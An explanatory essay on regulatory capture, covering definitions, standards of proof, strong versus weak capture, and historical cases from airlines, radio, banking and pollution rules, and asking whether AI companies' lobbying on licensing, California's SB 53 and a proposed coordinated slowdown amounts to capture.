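# Regulatory capture that weakens safety oversight, and whether AI governance shows it

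## What regulatory capture is and the two directions it can take

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the rules that govern it, or the agency that enforces them, toward its own interests and away from the public's. Political scientists and economists have used the idea since the 1950s, including to study the agencies that oversee railways, airlines, banks and oil drilling. It is now a common charge in arguments about artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable systems write their own safety policies and lobby on the laws that would bind them.

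Accusations of regulatory capture take two opposite forms. In one, large firms win strict rules to keep competitors out. In the other, firms get the rules loosened or persuade the agency to stop enforcing them. Critics worried about the first will distrust a tough AI safety law that the largest companies support, while critics worried about the second will distrust a weak law that the same companies support. Because both groups call it capture, they can easily misunderstand each other. Wei, Ezell and colleagues noted in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study based on 17 interviews with policy experts, that most people who write about AI governance use the term only for rules that shut out competitors.

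### A strict definition and some looser ones

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, "consistently or repeatedly" directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Capture can occur in the law itself, when a legislature passes a tilted statute, or in its application, when an agency fails to enforce a good one. The definition covers both versions of capture but is hard to satisfy, since it excludes single bad decisions and agencies that drift or make mistakes with no push from the industry.

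Other writers define capture more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, takes its definition from a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who included any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a lobbyist who talks a legislator out of a badly drafted clause has taken part in capture, even if the public gains. Wei and colleagues take a middle position. They require a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence, but not proof that the industry meant harm. They also stress that some industry participation is unavoidable and useful, since regulators need technical knowledge that companies have.

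Whether AI companies have taken part in capture depends heavily on the definition. They plainly have under Dal Bó's definition, because they influence policy. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires more than influence, so showing influence is only the first step in the investigation.

### Entry barriers, corrosion and culture

In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. The economist George Stigler made this form famous in 1971 with his theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. The best American example is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct federal agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In 1975 a Justice Department official, Donald Baker, told a Senate hearing that such agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the firms they oversaw. Carpenter and Moss think the Board comes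 closer than any other American case to a full demonstration of capture, but they find the evidence that the airlines' own actions caused the policy "elusive".

In corrosive capture, the other direction, firms make regulation less strict, in its wording, application or enforcement, than the law intended or the public interest requires. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described an example from American banking. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, let the mortgage lender IndyMac backdate injections of capital, so the bank looked sounder than it was and avoided extra restrictions from the federal deposit insurer. The regulator loosened oversight by declining to apply its own rules, without repealing any. Whether the episode meets the strict definition depends on what IndyMac did to bring it about.

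A regulator can also weaken rules made by others. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the same office and the regulator of national banks ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the institutions they supervised. This is called preemption, which means that national law overrides state or local law. Preemption can replace fifty sets of rules with a single good one, but it can also remove strict rules and put little in their place.

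In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. But they do not treat all deregulation as corrosive capture. When elected politicians loosen a rule and voters re-elect them, the change has democratic approval that it would lack if an agency had quietly loosened the rule itself, so it is less likely to meet the definition.

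An industry can reach either result through cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that serving it serves the public. The industry then doesn't need to bribe or threaten them. Kwak gives three reasons this might happen: people trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those with higher status, and listen to those they know socially. He describes a 2010 visit to a large financial company by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. An executive from another office introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the company's existing regulator.

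The psychology has decent experimental support. In one study that Kwak cites, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned them at random. That falls well short of showing that a particular regulator made a particular decision because of whom she identified with. In a later blog post, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) conceded that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, and that data on things like regulators' social ties are hard to find.

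Carpenter and Moss expect cultural capture to help firms loosen regulation more than it helps them create entry barriers, because a whole industry can unite behind the message that regulation costs too much more easily than behind a barrier that helps some firms and hurts others. They also hold cultural capture to the same standard of proof as every other kind. A shared outlook counts as capture only if firms set out to create it for their own benefit and the public loses by it.

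### What it takes to prove capture

That standard has three parts. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a regulation should:

1. state an account of the public interest that others can contest and might show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from that public interest and toward the industry;
3. show that the industry acted, and intended, to bring about the shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

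The account of the public interest has to come first because the other steps depend on it. Engstrom (2013), a legal scholar who called for more rigorous use of the term, pointed out that nobody can say policy has moved away from the public interest without some idea of what the public interest is. The claim also depends on what the policy would have been without the industry's influence. Carpenter, writing on the website ProMarket, suggested reading the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. An investigator can then measure how far an agency has departed from its statute to suit the industry.

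This works less well for AI, where much of the argument is about what the statutes should be. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals that AI regulation should have. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The list also included innovation, competitiveness and legal certainty, which can conflict with strict safety rules. A person who puts innovation first and a person who puts safety first could disagree about whether the same amendment moved toward the public interest or away from it.

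Kwak ran into this difficulty with the financial crisis of 2007–2009. He is critical of the deregulation that preceded it and thinks particular decisions, such as the treatment of IndyMac, are hard to defend, but he declined to call the whole programme capture. A bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad given what people knew at the time, and there were respectable arguments for deregulation. For instance, banks might have offered cheaper credit if they did not have to comply with fifty states' limits on credit card fees.

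Many loose claims of capture point to who gained from a regulation without establishing what caused it. Every regulation moves money around, so somebody always gains. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners is therefore "virtually certain to succeed". For example, once large American firms had complied with limits on cotton dust, a workplace hazard, they stopped asking for changes to the rule. The economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred in 1992 that they now valued the cost of compliance as a barrier against newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many points at which American politics can block a change, or broad public support for the rule would also explain the firms' silence.

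Inferring regulatory capture from the fact that an industry benefited can be badly wrong, as a case from early radio shows. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Existing stations benefited because a narrow band left less room for competitors, and the decision became a textbook example of capture. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record, they found essentially no evidence of capture and no sign that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision as a way to keep costs down and reception good.

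Motive is also poor evidence of capture, because nearly every firm would like lower costs and fewer competitors, whether or not its industry captured its regulator. Even a written statement of motive can mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would lean further toward the railways as it aged. The letter is evidence only that one interested party predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it for decades as proof that capture happened. Establishing whether the commission took the railways' side requires examining what it did.

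*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying to the framing of public debate, and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The list is a useful guide to what AI companies do. However, a news report of lobbying is evidence of industry action and does not show whether a policy changed or whether the lobbying changed it. Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure the extent of capture.

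The strict test may also miss real cases of capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit. They accept that risk because they think false alarms are currently far more common. Lobbying happens largely in private, which is why Wei and colleagues relied on anonymous interviews, and the test will not detect capture by an industry that leaves no records. For AI, a failure to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that there is none, particularly where the companies hold most of the relevant information.

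### Strong and weak capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak when the public is still better off with the compromised regulation than with none, and strong when the regulation is so bad that the public would be better off scrapping or replacing it. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare.

A footnote to their chapter turns this into simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefits of a regulation to society, K its costs, and C the loss that capture causes, whether through lower benefits or higher costs. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the smallest net benefit at which the regulation is worth having, which may be zero or more. An uncaptured regulation is worth having if B − K is at least η. Capture is strong when

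B − K − C < η

and weak when the regulation stays at or above that level in spite of the loss.

An invented safety rule has benefits of 100 a year, costs of 40 and a cutoff of 10. Without capture, it yields a net benefit of 60. If the industry persuades the agency to inspect half as often, benefits fall by 45 but firms save 15 in compliance costs, so the net loss C is 30. The rule still yields 100 − 40 − 30 = 30, which is above the cutoff, so the capture is weak. The capture would be strong if C exceeded 50. At a loss of 55, for example, the rule would yield only 5, and society would do better to try something else.

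Whether capture is strong or weak depends on the net benefit left after the loss, not on the size of the loss alone. Suppose another hypothetical rule has benefits of 60 and costs of 45, for a small net benefit of 15. A loss of 10 reduces that to 5, which is below the same cutoff of 10, so the capture is strong even though C is a third of what it was in the inspection example.

All of these quantities are hard to observe, and for an AI safety law that aims to prevent rare disasters, any estimate of B would be largely guesswork. The sketch still helps in comparing remedies. If capture is weak, abolishing the regulation loses a net benefit. If strong capture has turned a rule into a barrier against competitors, abolition may be right. But if strong capture has weakened a safety rule, abolition would mostly complete the weakening. Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing the whole arrangement in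 that case, as the US government did with its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010.

### When a strict rule pays the firm it binds

A company may want a rule that costs it money if the rule also keeps rivals out. In another invented example, a strict rule costs an established firm 100 a year and is too expensive for some would-be rivals, who stay out of the market. Without the rule, those rivals would enter and take part of the firm's annual profit. The firm is better off with the rule if that part is more than 100.

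Obeying the rule costs the firm 100, so the firm gains only if rivals would otherwise take more than 100 of its profit. If they would take 150, the firm comes out 50 ahead and has reason to support the rule, but if they would take only 60, it ends up 40 worse off and has reason to fight it.

If the rule exempts small firms and all the would-be rivals are small, they enter whether or not the rule exists. The established firm loses the same profit to them either way, so the rule only adds to the firm's costs.

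| Profit that rivals would take | Firm's gain if the rule binds everyone | Firm's gain if small firms are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 − 100 = −40 | −100 |
| 150 | 150 − 100 = +50 | −100 |

The exemption removes the barrier only if it covers the firms that would compete. If the strongest rivals are already too large to qualify, or expect to outgrow the exemption soon, some of the barrier remains.

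A firm's support for a rule is also a limited guide to which kind of capture to look for. In the earlier example, the firm whose rivals would take 60 loses 40 under the rule because compliance costs it 100. If it can cut that cost to 50 while the rule still keeps those rivals out, it gains 10 instead. Such a firm would want the law to exist but be weaker, at least as it applied to itself, so its lobbyists might endorse the bill in public and work on the details in private. Such gains show only a motive, and a rule that enriches an established firm can still be well worth having for the public.

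### The terms of AI governance

AI legislation already contains a real exemption of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a state law on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, has a stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In ordinary usage, a frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The law defines the term as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall only on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The exemption is partial, because smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents. By the logic of the invented example, though, the law gives large companies little protection from small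 competitors.

The main duty on the large developers is to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Before any law required these frameworks, companies were writing them as voluntary commitments, which are public promises they have no legal duty to make or keep. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 organisations, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit.

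California's lawmakers found that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry practice, but that some reported too little to protect the public. They therefore made publication compulsory. Each developer still sets its own thresholds for what counts as dangerous. The law holds developers to the frameworks they wrote, which makes their commitments harder to break but does little to make them stricter.

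Delegation is a different arrangement, in which a regulator assigns inspection or approval work to the firm it regulates or to the firm's employees, as the US aviation regulator did with Boeing. The regulator keeps the legal power to approve or refuse the product, but it relies on the company's employees for much of the checking.

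## The view that safety rules mainly protect large incumbents

People who suspect that a tough AI law would mostly help the biggest AI companies are applying Stigler's theory that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler treated laws that hurt the industry they cover, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, as exceptions.

Stigler began from the fact that governments, unlike companies, can coerce people. An industry with political influence could ask the government for cash, but cash attracts newcomers who want a share. His example was the American limit on oil imports, which he thought cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive if refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery. He concluded that any industry with enough political power "will seek to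 control entry".

He supported this with evidence from trucking. The number of federally licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew greatly, and more than 5,000 applications for new licences arrived each year. He also compared the weight limits that 48 states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened railways mostly on short journeys, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short, and he found them. The average rail haul, the number of trucks on farms and the quality of the roads together explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

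A legislature that only wanted to protect its roads would also consider their quality, so the statistics are weak evidence of motive. A rule in Texas and Louisiana is stronger evidence. It limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, to 7,000 pounds, but let trucks that served only one carry 14,000. Concern for road surfaces doesn't seem to explain the difference.

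Stigler expected regulation to help existing firms at the expense of newcomers, but his theory, unlike the popular version, did not predict that the largest firms would gain most. This difference matters for AI. He thought politics gave small firms more influence than their share of the market would. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent.

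### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board allowed no new trunk airlines (major long-distance carriers) between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's paper. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of Carpenter and Moss's book, describes a consensus that the public gained when the government opened up air travel in the 1970s.

The airlines' part in causing the policy is less clear, as Carpenter and Moss pointed out. The way the policy ended adds to the doubt. Wallach, drawing on a history by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, recounts that the leaders of the Board and similar commissions came to accept the criticism and began reforming their own agencies. Congress followed, and the industries resisted surprisingly little. An industry that controlled its regulator should have been able to fight harder, although companies sometimes give up when they expect to lose.

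The Board is also an imperfect model for a safety regulator. It could refuse entry to a safe airline because it thought there were already enough airlines, whereas a safety rule keeps out only firms that can't or won't meet the standard. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar whose chapter Wallach discusses, thinks the old theory fits poorly with newer agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which cover many industries at once. Firms now mostly argue with these agencies about how strict the rules should be.

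Some evidence concerns health and safety rules specifically. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas reported that workplace safety and environmental regulation fell more heavily on small firms, and they called this predation. Carpenter and Moss object that Bartel and Thomas inferred a purpose from a statistical association. In the 2000s the tobacco company Philip Morris lobbied for federal regulation of tobacco, which Congress enacted in 2009. Wallach finds it easy to believe that the company wanted to keep out upstart competitors. The Philip Morris case is a better example than most because the lobbying and the new law are both on record. But a law that regulates cigarettes may well benefit the public whatever Philip Morris wanted, and in that case it isn't capture.

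### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained how a rule can serve an industry even when most of its supporters are sincere. In his example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it too because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply the moral argument, so politicians can vote for the ban without appearing to help the bootleggers.

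The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI. The Baptists are AI safety advocates, most of whom it accepts are sincere, and the bootleggers are the leading AI companies. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and future entrants, and future entrants have no lobbyists, since many of them don't exist yet. Because lawmakers depend on the leading companies to explain the technology, those companies can influence the legal definitions that determine who bears the costs.

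The leading AI companies have a motive to support rules that would reduce competition. According to R Street, the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. But R Street also mentions a second motive, which is to get involved early and prevent harsher rules. A company with that motive would want a mild law, and might not care much whether the law affected its rivals.

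Almost every rule benefits someone, so Noll's warning about searching for winners also applies to searching for bootleggers. A bigger problem is that R Street treats the result of such a coalition as if the industry had lobbied alone, with the same costs to consumers and innovation. This leaves out any harm the rule prevents, which is the main thing the Baptists and their opponents disagree about.

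### The 2023 dispute over licensing

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) reported. The agency could also take a licence away. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reports that the proposal also included testing before release. Six days later, OpenAI called for an international authority to inspect and restrict systems above a capability threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

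In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin says he can't recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology start-ups, said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", in which nobody could enter the AI business without fleets of lawyers and policy staff (Fortune, 2023). He also titled a section of an essay on AI "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023). Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in October 2023.

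Licensing is the closest thing AI companies have proposed to what the Civil Aeronautics Board did. An agency would have to approve a product before it went on sale, so a slow or timid agency could hold up a newcomer for months while existing products stayed on the market. Meta had a particular reason to worry because it published its models for anyone to download. Withdrawing a company's licence wouldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already copied, so an agency that wanted to be able to reverse its decisions might refuse to license any open model, however small the company behind it.

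But the idea also came from people outside the companies that stood to gain. Gary Marcus, a professor and frequent critic of OpenAI, told the same hearing that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation for AI. The barrier would also not have stopped every competitor. Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no power over what arrived from abroad, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong competing model. Stigler himself accepted that entry into some industries is too difficult to control.

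Congress has not created the licensing agency Altman proposed. Under the three-part test, his proposal is evidence that the industry acted and, some would say, of its intent. But policy did not shift, so this was at most an attempt at capture.

### The 2026 charge against a coordinated slowdown

The accusation returned in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the major AI companies slow down together, with outside evaluators working inside the companies to check that they did. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, replied that the companies wanted an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel. He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He wrote that if the companies insisted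 on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

The columnist Erick Erickson, who quoted this exchange in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), made the fullest case for Sacks's side. He noted that Amodei had said it was helpful for the government to mediate the discussions because of antitrust law. Amodei also asked Congress to require outside audits but did not mention product liability. Erickson found this suspicious because an audit costs a large company about as much as a small one, while liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. He also pointed out that two of Anthropic's investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund groups that campaign for AI regulation.

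The antitrust worry is reasonable. When competitors agree to release better products more slowly, customers can lose out, even if the companies mean well. The investors' donations are weaker evidence, since both men were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed. They may have invested because of their beliefs rather than adopted the beliefs to protect an investment.

The plan's effect on competitors depends on whether they have to follow it. Erickson writes that Meta's open models trail the best closed models by about four months. If only the leaders slow down, Meta catches up and they lose their lead. The slowdown protects the leaders only if the government imposes it on everyone, or adds requirements that Meta and smaller companies find harder to meet. Erickson expects this, and he may be right, but he is predicting what a future law would contain.

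### What the radio case does to the argument

Most of these accusations start from who would gain, and scholars who reasoned the same way misunderstood the 1927 decision not to widen the radio band. Space on the band was scarce. The Federal Radio Commission (1927) had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths, and one of its commissioners said there was "no present hope" for several hundred applicants for new stations.

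The commission held four days of public hearings. According to Wallach, who draws on Moss and Decker's research, engineers feared that new channels would cause interference. Manufacturers feared that existing radios would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to give up more of the spectrum to commercial stations. The broadcasters, who had supposedly captured the decision, disagreed among themselves, and some were among the strongest supporters of a wider band. The commission's annual report, however, describes "united opposition" to widening at the hearings, which is hard to reconcile with a split among broadcasters. But the commission was summarizing support for its own decision, so its report is probably not the best record of who dissented.

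The economist Thomas Hazlett, the main proponent of the capture story, relied heavily on a single magazine. The historian Richard John, writing on ProMarket in 2025, accepts Moss and Decker's account of the interests involved. Hazlett still sees broadcasters' influence in the period, and in *From the Beginning, Politics Triggered Broadcasting* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) he said that lawmakers and broadcasters drove the Radio Act of 1927. But that claim concerns the law that created the commission, so it could be right even if he is wrong about the band.

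In *Capturing History*, Decker and Moss (2014) trace the mistake to Stigler's advice to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual effects. A scholar who follows this advice sees that broadcasters gained, concludes that they must have arranged it, and then counts the case as support for the theory that industries arrange their own regulation. This is circular, because the conclusion that broadcasters arranged it already assumes the theory. It would be equally circular to argue that OpenAI must have wanted a licence in order to keep out rivals because a licence would have that effect.

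One debunked case doesn't show that incumbents rarely capture regulation to keep out competitors. Even so, according to a 2021 ProMarket retrospective on Stigler's work, examples of industries opposing new regulation "seem too numerous to ignore", and economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends. The more modest claim that survives in that account is that regulators will always hear from industry, and other interests have to organise if they want the same attention.

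### Laws that apply only to the largest developers

Laws like California's, which place their heaviest duties on the largest developers, do not fit well with the view that safety rules protect incumbents. Erickson imagines a federal approval process that depends on model size and says that Anthropic would clear the threshold and start-ups would not. Such a process, like any exemption for small firms, would hold back only a start-up that wanted to grow into a rival of Anthropic, and that start-up would presumably have a lot of money by then.

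Critics can fairly reply that thresholds can fall. A legislature can lower them, and a threshold based on computing power effectively falls as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $80 million today would cost $20 million in four years and $5 million in eight, so a fixed threshold would gradually reach much smaller companies. A separate revenue test, like California's, protects those companies from the heaviest duties for as long as lawmakers keep it.

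A law may also favor leading companies by codifying what they already do. If compliance costs $10 million a year and a leading company already spends $9 million of that voluntarily, the law costs it only $1 million more, while a newcomer that had done none of the work must pay the full $10 million. This advantage may be small. For a newcomer with $500 million in revenue, $10 million is 2 percent, which seems unlikely to decide whether it competes at the frontier. The burden would be much heavier if the law required months of waiting for approval, or if its threshold fell to cover companies a tenth of that size.

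A law with high thresholds that mainly requires companies to publish information is a poor tool for keeping out competitors, much less effective than a licensing system with low thresholds and an agency free to refuse applicants.

### Crying capture to avoid regulation

Supporters of AI regulation sometimes reply that companies that don't want rules have an incentive to describe them as a plot by their competitors, a tactic that some call reverse regulatory capture. The argument appeals to people who distrust big business and might otherwise support regulation. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away, and Sacks is a venture capitalist.

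Wallach says the charge of capture is useful in politics because someone who makes it no longer has to explain what is wrong with an agency's policy, and can dismiss anyone who defends the policy as a tool of special interests. He was mainly complaining about scholars who wanted more regulation, so opponents of regulation aren't the only ones tempted to make the charge.

The reverse-capture argument is a good reason to check the accusers' claims, but it can't show that the claims are false. OpenAI's motive is weak evidence that it sought a licence to shut out rivals, and Andreessen's motive is equally weak evidence that he was wrong to say so. Sacks's investments, for example, have no bearing on whether METR is too close to Anthropic, which depends on who pays for METR's work and who works there.

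## The view that industry more often weakens the rules

In Moss and Carpenter's expert judgement, industry pressure to reduce regulation is "probably now considerably more common" than efforts to expand it. They did not count cases, and they still broadly agree with a 2006 review that found scarce evidence on the causes and consequences of capture. Their claim is also about pressure, which becomes capture under the three-part test only if it moves policy away from the public interest.

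Their main reason is the change that Posner described, from agencies that oversaw one industry, such as the Civil Aeronautics Board, to health, safety and environmental agencies that oversee many. A paint manufacturer can't ask such an agency to keep out a rival on the grounds that the country already has enough paint, but it can ask for a looser limit on fumes.

Firms also find it easier to agree on cutting costs than on tightening rules. Suppose a rule costs ten firms money every year. All ten would save money if it were repealed, so they can share a lobbyist and a message. If a stricter version would drive the three smallest firms out of business, the other seven might gain, but those three would fight it.

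The change in regulators is a weaker reason to expect corrosive capture in AI, because an agency that licensed frontier developers would oversee a few companies in one industry, much as the Board did. The point about agreement applies better to AI. AI companies disagree about how the law should treat openly published models, but every company subject to a testing requirement would save on compliance if it were removed.

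### Bank regulators and state mortgage laws

Carpenter and Moss's main example of corrosive capture is the rulings in which two federal bank regulators overrode state mortgage laws. The laws were not repealed, but states could no longer apply them to the lenders those regulators supervised. Carpenter and Moss add that such preemption became a favourite means of deregulation under President George W. Bush, and that banks could choose the legal form that put them under the least rigorous regulator. A lender could therefore escape a state's rules without a vote in any legislature.

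The rulings made oversight less strict, but that alone does not meet the test for capture. Carpenter and Moss present the case as plausible capture and do not trace what the banks did to obtain the rulings. The regulators could also have sincerely believed that uniform rules would make credit cheaper, the kind of argument that made Kwak hesitate.

Two chapters in Carpenter and Moss's book cast doubt on other well-known examples. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, some officials at the offshore drilling regulator had taken bribes and lavish gifts from the firms they oversaw. Christopher Carrigan nonetheless found that the public broadly supported the agency's emphasis on energy production and that legislators had given it aims that could conflict. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied the federal mine safety agency and found that political appointees affected enforcement beyond the industry's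 influence. In Wallach's account of their work, lenient enforcement can be the policy of an elected pro-business government. Miners are no safer when leniency has this source, but hiring more independent inspectors wouldn't fix it.

Carpenter is more willing to see corrosive influence at the Food and Drug Administration, which relies on fees from the drug companies whose products it reviews. Wallach reports that Carpenter found evidence against the entry-barrier explanation there, but thinks the fees may have let the industry shape the debate about how to regulate drugs and so led to hurried and lax reviews.

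### Whether weakening a rule counts as capture

In *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, Posner (2014) agrees that firms now mostly want weaker rules, but he doesn't think "capture" is the right word for their efforts to get them. He defines capture as the subversion of agencies by the firms they regulate, and he excludes laws that a legislature meant to serve those firms. In the old cases, as he sees them, firms took control of an agency and used it against competitors. A firm that lobbies for lower compliance costs isn't taking control of an agency, so he suggests retiring the term.

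Moss and Carpenter reply that they accept Posner's account of how regulation changed but prefer a broader definition of capture. The dispute is therefore mostly about the definition, and Posner's view of the facts supports their claim that industry more often weakens the rules. But his definition would make a large difference for AI, because much of the lobbying concerns what legislatures will enact, and under his definition even a law written to please the companies wouldn't be capture.

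Wallach complains that the book has a double standard. It treats old claims of capture, which supported deregulation, with great suspicion, but some of its chapters apply much less scrutiny to new claims that support more regulation. His best example is Susan Webb Yackee's chapter on rules that the Department of Transportation wrote between 2002 and 2005. She inferred capture where business took a disproportionate part in rulemaking for a sustained period and consistently got its way against other political actors. She offered no account of the public interest, and Wallach points out that her data would look the same if business had had the better arguments.

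He objects for a similar reason to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's chapter on tobacco, which attributes opposition to the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s to capture by the industry. But every former chief counsel of the agency also opposed the attempt. The statute seemed to require the agency to take tobacco off the market, and even people with no sympathy for the industry could worry that this might create a black market.

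These criticisms count more against the chapters than against the definition. By Carpenter and Moss's own standard of proof, Yackee's evidence establishes influence but not capture. But Wallach is right that someone who already wants stricter rules can easily treat every lenient decision as proof that industry captured the regulator.

### Counting which way business pushes

American agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and invite comments before issuing the final one. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business had an important influence on the final rules, and that influence grew with the share of comments that came from business. Firms could use this influence to loosen rules or to raise barriers to competitors, so the finding doesn't show whether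 industry more often weakens the rules.

Business groups also lobby the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews agencies' rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015), a study of more than 1,500 rules, found that a rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* adds that business lobbyists typically seek changes that weaken public protections, but this is an advocacy group's reading of the study.

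Air pollution rules provide better evidence on the direction of changes. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) compared the draft and final versions of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules limiting toxic emissions from different industries, and classified the significant changes as weakening or strengthening the rule. Industry supplied 81 percent of the comments on an average rule, and public interest groups supplied 4 percent. An average rule had 13 significant changes. Of all the significant changes, 83 percent weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement.

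Comments that asked for weaker rules were also more successful. The agency rejected about a third of them, compared with more than half of those that asked for stronger rules. Public interest groups may have asked for bigger changes, which are harder to make at that stage because the agency might have to publish a new draft and start again.

The agency based its limits on the cleanest plants in each industry, so firms that already ran clean plants had some reason to defend strict limits against dirtier competitors. If firms had mainly wanted to raise their rivals' costs, more of the changes would probably have made the limits stricter.

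One reason for caution is that the coders who classified the changes often disagreed. On one measure their reliability score was only 0.36, and Wagner and colleagues regarded scores well below 0.75 as weak. The coders also couldn't reliably separate large changes from small ones. The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments, but also with the number of public interest comments, perhaps because contentious rules attract more comments from both groups and more changes.

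The draft is also an imperfect baseline. An agency that expects to bargain might propose more than it wants, and some of the changes may have corrected mistakes. But industry had many chances to soften the draft before the agency published it. In that period, the agency recorded an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups.

Even if the 83 percent figure is right, these rules were probably much better than nothing, so if this was capture, it looks like the weak kind. Toxic emissions from large plants had been effectively unregulated until Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. Courts ordered the agency to issue 73 percent of the rules after it missed legal deadlines, almost certainly in suits brought by public interest groups.

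These studies do not measure how often industry weakens rules across the whole economy. *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), which studied 98 policy issues, cautions that scholars are "more equivocal" than popular accounts about how often business gets what it wants. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, although large firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

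### Why the direction matters for the remedy

Abolishing a rule is a much better remedy for entry-barrier capture than for corrosive capture. Suppose the industry gets enforcement cut for the invented safety rule, which has benefits of 100 a year and costs of 40, until the benefits fall to 20 and the costs to 15. The net benefit drops from 60 to 5. Abolishing the rule would lose that 5, while restoring the original enforcement would bring the net benefit back to 60.

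Now suppose that established firms had instead turned the rule into a barrier that prevents little harm and keeps prices high. If its benefits are 10 a year and its costs are 40, the public loses 30 a year, and abolishing the rule ends the loss.

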